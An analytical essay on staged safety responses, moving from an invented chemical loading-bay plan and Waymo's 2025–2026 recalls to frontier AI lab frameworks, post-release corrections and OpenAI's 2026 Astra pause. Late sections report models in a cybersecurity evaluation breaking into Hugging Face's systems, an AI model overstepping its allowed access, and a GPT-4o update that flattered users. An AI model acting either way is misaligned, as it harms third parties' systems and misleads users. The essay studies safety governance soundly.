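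The results are weaker evidence for using agents in a real plant than the table might suggest. Each combination had only one run, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The simulated plant also paused while the agent was thinking. After one of the pump failures, the plant would stop in about seven minutes without intervention, and detecting that failure took two minutes in a separate test. That would leave about five minutes to respond, but Mistral 7B with simulation took an average of 405 seconds per decision. The models tested are small and much stronger ones are now available, but those would also have to respond in time.

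A plant stop in this study usually means that an interlock worked as intended. The agents were preserving production, and most of the money they saved came from avoiding stops, which were assumed to cost $20,000 each. The study did not measure whether the agents prevented accidents. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, no single action the researchers tested kept the plant within its limits, and the best available choice was to escalate.

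An agent could reasonably start standby equipment while independent interlocks protect the plant, but this evidence does not justify counting the agent as a protection layer. At the loading bay, it could sort flagged clips for an engineer to review. It should not be able to postpone a stop or decide when to restart.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

If a system is dependable in most conditions, a company can stop using it in the others. To do this, the company needs a way to recognize the excluded conditions before the system enters them, preferably one that doesn't depend on the learned component.

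On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its service, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. When the company filed the recall report on 6 May, 16 days after the restrictions took effect, it was still developing the permanent remedy. Restrictions are useful partly because a company can apply them before it knows how to correct the software.

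The response could have come earlier. Texas Public Radio reports that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier that April. Waymo's chronology in the recall report begins on 20 April and does not include this case. The car may have been on a slower road, but the incident was the kind of near miss that should start a review.

The restrictions soon proved insufficient too. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and floodwater stranded several Waymo cars. The company told the newspaper AJC (2026) that flooding had begun before the official flash flood advisory. Waymo also used other inputs, but these evidently didn't keep the cars out of the water either. It did not tell the paper how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. The restrictions relied on predictions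 of where it would flood, so the cars still needed a safe response to floods that nobody predicted.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service for a week and paused in several other cities, according to AJC. *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reports that passengers in San Antonio could ride again in September, after the company had adjusted its weather alerts and improved the software's detection of floodwater. But on 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

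A regulator can also narrow the conditions in which a system may operate. In the same week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Checking whether a car is on a freeway is much easier than checking whether a road is likely to flood, so a restriction like this is easier to enforce.

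Narrowing a system's permitted use can also move risk elsewhere. Cars barred from freeways make the same trips on streets with more pedestrians. If the chemical works bans deliveries in low sun, drivers might hurry to finish before the ban starts, or arrive after dark, when the camera may work no better. Before a restriction takes effect, someone should work out where the excluded activity will go.

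### Handing over to a simpler system

A fallback must be ready, must not share the fault that triggered the handover, and must work well enough for as long as it is in control. The Simplex architecture meets these conditions by design for some control tasks. At the loading bay, the gas detector is the obvious fallback for the camera, but it is good enough by itself only for a short time.

With both sensors working independently and the valve tested twice a year, the bay has 0.0000875 deaths a year. If the camera were out of action all year, the detector and the valve would fail to isolate 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 of leaks, and the risk would be 0.025 × 0.051 = 0.001275. The share of loading time f that can pass without the camera, while the yearly total stays within the target of 0.0001, is:

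f = (0.0001 − 0.0000875) / (0.001275 − 0.0000875) = 0.0105

That is about 1 percent, or five minutes in an eight-hour day, so the company can't keep using the detector until the end of the shift if the camera has no usable view.

It can combine the detector with other measures. If people stay out of the bay for nine-tenths of the loading time, the required factor falls to 50, as it did with flow meters in the earlier example. This assumes that leaks are no more likely while the driver is connecting the hose than during the rest of the loading. If they are more likely then, the required factor is higher than 50. A worker outside the bay who watches the hose and has a button that closes the valve could do the job of the flow meters, if that worker misses no more than 1 leak in 10 and does not miss too many of the same leaks as the detector.

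A person makes a good fallback only if they stay familiar with the job. Someone who watches a hose twice a year may have forgotten what a small leak looks like, so the plant should include hose watching in its regular drills.

### When stopping is safe

Whether stopping a machine is safe depends mainly on what continues after it stops. The danger from a factory press comes from its own movement. Once the ram has stopped and a brake or prop holds it in place, the danger is under control, and the worst consequence is usually lost production. The brake or prop is necessary because a heavy ram can fall when the power goes off.

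A car that stops can block the traffic around it. Futurism reports that in March 2026 a stationary Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route.

Engineers call the safe state of an automated car its minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. The same test is useful for a response plan, because a plan that counts any stationary car as safe will seem safer than it is in practice.

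Pulling over is usually better, but it needs a suitable place. One passenger in the Atlanta flood told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over at a church whose parking area was also under water. A car company therefore needs a ranked list of places to stop and a way to check each one for the hazard that made the car stop.

If a hospital switches off a model that predicts sepsis, patients still develop sepsis, and staff have to find those cases another way. The University of Michigan's pause in April 2020 was a reasonable response to too many alerts as long as nurses and doctors kept checking patients themselves. The same pause would be much riskier in a hospital that had reduced those checks because it relied on the model. Before introducing such a system, a hospital should write down the manual procedure that would replace it, estimate how many staff the procedure needs,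 and practise it.

The loading bay is more like the press, because closing the valve stops the supply and a tanker can wait. But gas that has already escaped can still burn, so the plan also has to get people out. Closing the valve suddenly at full flow strains the hose, so the system should slow the pump first unless there is an actual leak.

### The full plan for the loading bay

The level 1 action is mild but does reduce the risk. If people enter the bay only to connect and disconnect hoses, and that takes a tenth of the loading time, the required factor is again 50. Even if the camera's miss rate had tripled to 15 percent, the bay would have a factor of about 118, assuming the sensors fail independently. The company can therefore keep loading while an engineer investigates.

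Level 2 starts automatically because the bay has only about five minutes a day to spare without the camera. Level 3 has no substitute arrangement, since there may be no working leak sensor.

| Level | Trigger | Action | Owner | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None of those below | Load as usual, record each puff, and test the wall target and parking switch weekly | Shift operator | Not needed |
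| 1: The evidence may be out of date | The monitor flags more than 2 percent of clips in a week; more than a quarter of loading hours fall in low sun; the camera misses seven puffs in a quarter | People enter only to connect and disconnect hoses. An engineer reviews the clips within two working days and stages leaks in the doubtful conditions. Level 2 restrictions start after 14 days without a decision | Process safety engineer, with a named deputy | The engineer has found the cause. Flagged clips stay below 1.5 percent and low sun below a fifth of loading hours for two weeks. After missed puffs, the camera also passes a new set of staged leaks |
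| 2: The camera may be unable to detect a leak | The wall target is too faint in three clips in a row; the software fails to detect a parked tanker; the camera or its monitors stop sending data | The pump slows to a stop and the valve closes. The operator clears the bay and checks for gas from outside. Loading may resume with a watcher outside and people present for at most a tenth of the time | Control system for the pause; shift operator for the rest | The wall target stays well above its limit for 30 minutes, and the software detects a tanker in a test. After three pauses with the same cause in a month, the plant manager removes those hours from the schedule |
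| 3: The bay may have no working leak sensor | A level 2 trigger occurs while the gas detector is out of service; a person finds a leak that both devices missed | The valve closes at once, all loading in the bay stops and everyone leaves. The emergency team checks for gas before anyone returns | Control system, or anyone who presses the stop button; shift supervisor for the evacuation | A technician tests the detector with bottled gas, and the camera passes the level 2 test. After a missed leak, engineers also explain why both devices missed it. A safety manager with no production targets approves the restart |

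If either device detects a real leak, the valve still closes at once, whatever level the plan is at. The shift operator can start level 2 or 3 at any hour without asking anyone, but cannot cancel level 3. Nobody may change a trigger while its level is active.

The deadlines and return points, like the other figures for the bay, are invented, and the works would have to adjust them after drills. The most useful drill would be to cover the camera during a night delivery without warning the shift, then time how long it takes to clear the bay and post a watcher.

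## Correcting the system and returning it to service

Under the loading-bay plan, if the camera misses puffs, normal loading resumes only after an engineer has found the cause and the camera has passed new tests with staged leaks. Hazardous industries handle most repairs in much the same order. They find the cause, correct it, review the change for new hazards, test the equipment, and then return it to service.

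### Management of change

The review step is called management of change, and it requires someone to review a modification's effect on safety before the modification enters service. The American process safety regulation requires chemical plants to have written procedures that cover the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to authorize it. The Milford Haven refinery had modified its plant without such a review before the 1994 explosion.

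The regulation exempts a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the old part's design specification. Swapping a worn valve for another of the same model needs no review because its effect is local. A larger valve needs one, but an engineer can follow the pipe on a drawing and calculate the new pressure at the hose.

A retrained camera is never a replacement in kind, because retraining can change any of its outputs and no one can trace the effects on a drawing.

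Suppose the works keeps 600 video clips of staged leaks. The old software missed 30 of them and the retrained software misses 24, so the miss rate appears to fall from 5 percent to 4. But the retrained software may have corrected 20 of the old mistakes and made 14 new ones. If those 14 clips all show evening deliveries, which account for 60 of the 600, it now misses at least 23 percent of the evening leaks. The engineer should compare the two versions clip by clip and investigate every leak that only the old one caught.

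Replacing one module of a larger system can cause the same problem. Other modules use its output, and their developers tuned them to the old module's output. A new module can be more accurate on average and still cause a later module to make a decision it never made before.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo had a similar problem in 2025. Its cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The new method interacted badly with those features, according to Waymo's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car stopping for a school bus could now classify itself as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or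 its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, was still out.

According to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the priority-vehicle features were older. A reviewer who looked only at the new prediction method could reasonably have approved it, because the hazard arose in another part of the software. Test results may also have depended on the season, since most American schools close in July and a car on the road that month would meet few school buses.

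Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring found a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm folded back. Engineers later identified this as the first known case. A media report described a Waymo car in Atlanta that, on the same date, stopped at a school bus and then drove around it near children getting off. That report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025). The cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other incidents had very likely occurred.

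In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses, found the cause and wrote a correction. An internal safety committee decided on 30 October to release it outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell what caused any later change in the violation rate.

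Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported in a letter that there had been 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but in that case the assurance was premature.

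On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. She also asked about a software fix and a recall. The district says Waymo declined to pause, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*.

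Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It told FOX 7 Austin that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

### Violations after the update

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.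 Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

The November correction addressed cars wrongly concluding that they are in the way. In January, the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The hazard was the same but the cause was apparently different, so even a perfect repair of the first fault would not have prevented the January incident. After any repair, engineers need to test for the dangerous outcome as well as for the fault they corrected. Waymo could also require a second check of any "no" answer, because a wrong "no" can put a child at risk, while a wrong "yes" causes only a short delay.

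On 6 November 2026, the regulator closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the notice, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

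The majority is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the remedy date, while almost a year passed between that date and the query. Austin's figures suggest that the update helped. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count of violations rose from 19 in late November to 23 by 23 January. School was in session for about six weeks of that period, and the earlier rate would have produced about nine violations instead of four.

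But four is still too many if the update was supposed to fix the problem. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause, which the November correction may not have addressed.

Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but citations undercount violations, and the first known violation, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

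### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more did on 19 April, all after passing signs that the ramp was closed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day until it could find and address the root causes.

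The first measures targeted planned closures and ramp signs. In May, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better information about closures would not necessarily correct either weakness.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as first filed on 17 June, covered 3,871 vehicles and stated that Waymo would provide details of the remedy after deploying it. In the school-bus case, by contrast, every car had the remedy before the recall. Waymo had also limited where its cars could go while it worked on the flood recall, but it did not restrict driving at school times when Austin asked it to.

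The amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, describes software that recognizes construction zones better, prioritizes them more appropriately and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down protects workers even when the software has not confirmed that the car is in a zone. Remote staff also gained more ability to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. The report does not describe the tests that justified the return to freeway driving.

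The problem recurred, with Waymo's cars involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on its remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It involves the same kind of hazard as the June recall but has its own number and a larger scope. Rivers reports that it appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including a newer generation of the driving system. The June remedy evidently did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, but it is less clear whether that remedy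 was faulty or the later incidents had new causes.

The other November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

### How many encounters a repair needs

Suppose a company wants to show that a repaired car passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. By the formula used for the staged leaks, it would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence. In January 2026, Waymo told a local television station that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Blad. The table assumes that the repaired cars have 3,000 encounters a week and that the company decides before the trial how many failures to allow.

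| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Time at 3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 | 47,400 | 16 weeks |
| 2 | 63,000 | 21 weeks |

As with the staged leaks, a good repair could fail the shortest trial. A car that passes 1 bus in 20,000 has only a 22 percent chance of completing that trial.

Installing an update in stages limits the harm a faulty update can do, but it provides little evidence about rare faults. If a tenth of the fleet runs the new software for a week, those vehicles encounter about 300 school buses. A week without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 encounters. Waymo's entire rollout in November 2025 took 13 days.

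A company needs much less evidence to show that its cars do better than human drivers. If people illegally passed 1 stopped bus in 100, the company could show this with 299 encounters and no failures. Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin may therefore have been correct even if the fault rate was still far above 1 in 10,000. A regulator needs to know whether the evidence shows that the repair worked or only that the cars do better than human drivers.

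The number of encounters is harder to define for the freeway incidents. The 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November amount to about two a week. If the cars drive as much as before, a week and a half without an incident would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen, and 15 weeks would show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. But the incidents came in clusters, such as the seven on 18 May, so several cars may encounter the same closure. The company should count each closure as one trial, however many cars pass it, so the evidence will accumulate more slowly.

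Cars that stay off freeways do not produce this evidence. Engineers can collect it by testing the cars there with a trained person at the wheel who can take over, and counting each necessary takeover as a failure. They can also replay recorded encounters through the new software, which lets them reject a bad repair within hours. But other drivers in a recording can't react to what the new software does. The recordings also include the incidents that engineers used to design the repair, so success on those incidents shows little about how the software will handle new ones.

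### Changes approved in advance

If every retraining needed a full review, a company might put off useful corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices an alternative, called a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce a listed change without a new submission if it follows the plan and the change passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

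The plan moves the review earlier, before the company has paid for the change and wants to use it. It also sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The loading bay could use a small version of this plan.

| Change | Approved in advance? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Make the camera more sensitive, within a stated range | Yes | No more than one false closure a year, tested with the camera connected to a recorder |
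| Retrain on new pictures of the same chemical and tankers | Yes | An engineer has explained every recorded leak that only the old version caught, and the camera detects 59 new staged leaks in a row |
| Load a new chemical, move the camera or change the base model | No | Full review, starting with the hazard list |

The sensitivity change is about as close to a local repair as trained software allows. It leaves the trained numbers the same, so a camera that closes the valve at a lower score than before still catches every leak it used to catch, and the change needs no new tests with staged leaks.

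Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, extend the idea to continuous checks on autonomous robots. They treat certification as approval of a region of behaviour, B, and measure how far the system's current state, S(t), has moved outside it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the system stays inside the region. If the distance exceeds an agreed margin, a predetermined response begins. For systems whose software changes by design, Eide and Holt suggest measuring the distance from a set of pre-approved changes and cite the FDA's plans as a model.

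They concede that nobody can measure Δ as a single number. In practice it is a set of indirect measurements of the model, its tested abilities, its performance in use and its surroundings. Choosing those measurements is the hardest part, and it remains unsolved. Waymo's August release might have looked close to its predecessor on almost any average of a week's driving. But it differed dangerously at school buses, a rare situation that Δ would have captured only if someone had thought to measure it separately.

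The proposal's rule for retesting is more useful. It makes every confirmed failure that led to recertification a compulsory scenario in the new tests. Engineers will make sure the system passes those scenarios, so the tests also need new scenarios that the engineers have not seen.

Eide and Holt also distinguish between changes in a system and changes in its surroundings. When the surroundings change, they want the operator to recertify the system or revise its operating conditions, without reducing what it may do. That seems too lenient if recertification takes months. When too many deliveries happen in low sun, people must stay out of the loading bay until an engineer has new evidence, and a robot whose certificate no longer matches its surroundings calls for similar caution.

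### Fast updates and stable evidence

Fast updates limit how long a known fault stays in service. Waymo's correction reached every affected car 18 days after the decision to release it, and no owner had to visit a garage. If Waymo had waited ten weeks for statistical evidence, the affected cars would have kept driving past school buses with the fault uncorrected.

However, the count of successful trials starts again with each update. At the loading bay, a camera that the company retrains every month is exposed to only about 17 puffs of vapour per version. Even if it detects all 17, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 6. A version that stays in service for a year is exposed to 208 puffs, and if it detects them all, that limit falls to about 1 in 70.

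Recalls have a related problem, since they assume that the fault and the remedy stay the same. Waymo's cars normally receive each new software release, so the software the regulator is now examining may differ considerably from the November 2025 remedy. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo says it favours more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. That request is reasonable, but the company should also publish violation rates for each release so that outsiders can tell whether the changes are improvements.

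A company can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately when to install a correction and when to lift the restrictions. It can install an urgent correction after a few days of testing, as long as the restrictions stay in place until there is enough evidence to operate without them. Waymo partly did this on freeways in June, but it began lifting the restriction nine days after the first cars received the software. In Austin, it could have kept its cars away from school buses at busy times, or put trained drivers in the cars, while it gathered evidence about the new version.

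Going back to an earlier version is sometimes better than waiting or making a hurried correction. The old software is unchanged and has its own track record, so it is the nearest equivalent to a replacement in kind. But it still has its old faults, and its surroundings may have changed since it was last used. The loading bay's operators should keep the previous version of the camera's software ready to reinstall, along with its staged-leak results, and test it against any tanker or chemical introduced in the meantime.

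## Staged responses for general-purpose AI models

The camera at the loading bay detects one kind of event in one place, and engineers can stage that event to test it. Millions of people use general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many different tasks. Developers can't stage the worst events these models might help cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so AI companies have tied their graded responses to what a model can do.

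### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests each new model for it, and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before training it further.

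Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the next set in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

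| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI in a position to commit serious sabotage; AI that automates research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm |
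| Action | Safeguards against misuse for weapons; for automated research, also security projects, logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Mitigation plans prepared in advance, and a safety case before release |
| Owner | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
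| Way back | A strong argument that the risk is contained or, in one case, the loss of Anthropic's lead | Leadership accepts that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A governance body accepts the safety case |

The last row differs most from a mine's plan. Gas can fall back to its normal level, but a model normally keeps the abilities that crossed the threshold. The company can go ahead only by improving its safeguards or changing its rules.

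Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards. Anthropic then delays until its own safeguards are at least as good. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

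Anthropic's reason for saying that a delay may end when competitors catch up is that the total risk from AI depends on several developers, so one company's pause might only put less careful companies in front. Mining is different in this respect, and a mine would not reopen a gassy section because a neighboring mine had caught up. But Anthropic's approach means that a delay can end for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

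OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Critics have said the frameworks are vague about how good safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised that version's additional capability levels and stricter security standard but called the new governance section thin.

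### Risk thresholds and paired indicators

Engineers worked out the loading bay's safeguards from a target of no more than one death in 10,000 years. The companies' frameworks start from what a model can do and don't state how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose adding such a target.

They distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination. A capability threshold is a better guide. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

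Koessler and colleagues consider the risk threshold the best of the three in principle. A company that commits to a number beforehand has less room to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is tolerable. The number also helps the company divide its effort consistently among different dangers and leaves engineers free to change safeguards as they learn more.

However, estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward people for producing low estimates. Setting a limit also requires a value judgment about how to weigh harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. They argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable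 level of risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can translate a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds. The company first sets the tolerance, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses pairs of measurements. Each pair has a key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, as a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator as a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. For a given tolerance, each value of the risk indicator requires a minimum value of the control indicator.

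Suppose, as an invented example, that ten capable groups a year try to use a model for such an attack. The safeguards fail to stop a share s of the groups, and the model's help raises each of those groups' chance of success by u. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is then 10 × s × u. To keep this number at or below 0.1, which corresponds roughly to the 10 percent chance, s can be at most 0.01 / u.

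| Increase in the chance of success, u | Largest share that may get past the safeguards, s |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50 |

If the best available safeguards let 1 group in 10 through, the company has to stop when tests suggest that u is above 0.1. That value is the capability threshold, and anyone can see how the company arrived at it.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of ten groups. If there are 50, the same safeguards are adequate only up to u = 0.02. Campos and colleagues would get such numbers by surveying experts, asking them, for example, which tasks a model must master before it makes a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. There are few past attacks to check those answers against. The ignition figure for the loading bay was also uncertain, but a chemical company can at least consult records of other leaks.

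Campos and colleagues are stricter than Koessler and colleagues about the result. If the safeguards fall short of the required level, development must stop until they reach it. The estimates are rough, so Koessler and colleagues' more cautious use of them seems right for now. But even a rough calculation would improve on the current frameworks, whose readers can't tell whether "sufficiently minimize" allows one failure in a hundred or one in a million.

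### Corrections after release

Testing before release can miss a danger, so a developer also needs responses for a model that people are already using. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted these from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. From narrow to broad, the developer can:

- block particular users, or allow only customers it has vetted
- limit how much each user can do with the model
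- remove or filter an ability, for example by disconnecting a tool
- forbid a type of use, such as work in high-stakes settings
- withdraw the model altogether

Like a trigger action response plan, the proposal emphasizes preparation. A developer should have a team responsible for corrections, rehearse them, and warn business customers in advance that a model may become unavailable. A hospital or bank that has built a service on the model needs a fallback, as did the hospitals that relied on a sepsis alert. None of this works if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

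In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

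OpenAI responded quickly because it had an older version ready. Before release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good, similar to letting a miner stop work after smelling something odd.

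The capability thresholds did not apply in this case because flattery was not one of the tracked dangers. Such frameworks cover a few catastrophic harms, so a company also needs ordinary monitoring and a way to withdraw a model for other reasons.

Anthropic's best-known escalation came a month later, when it applied a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 before releasing it on 22 May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its announcement, explains that the company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule this out, which it had been able to do for earlier models. The new measures made the weights harder to steal and used additional AI classifiers to block answers that could help with such weapons.

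This is a sensible way to use an uncertain measurement. The Ontario mining guide similarly treats missing data as an increase in risk. This approach was also much less disruptive for Anthropic than a halt would have been, because the safeguards were ready and affected only a narrow range of questions.

### The Astra case of 2026

The clearest test of a framework so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring.

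A separate model, Astra, then did so well in tests that on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

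| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces the finding, pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules, and extends monitoring |
| 18 August | Reports that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical, the first model at that level |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited to selected users |

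The response had several features of a good industrial plan. OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" more than three weeks before it was sure. It restricted internal work, where the July accident had happened, as well as release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that under the new monitoring, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone who wants to continue therefore has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas managers in some coal mines continued by default. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

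The return to normal is harder to assess. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, wrote the new standards, judged that it met them, and released the model 27 days after the first announcement. That may have been enough time, but outsiders have no fixed standard to check it against.

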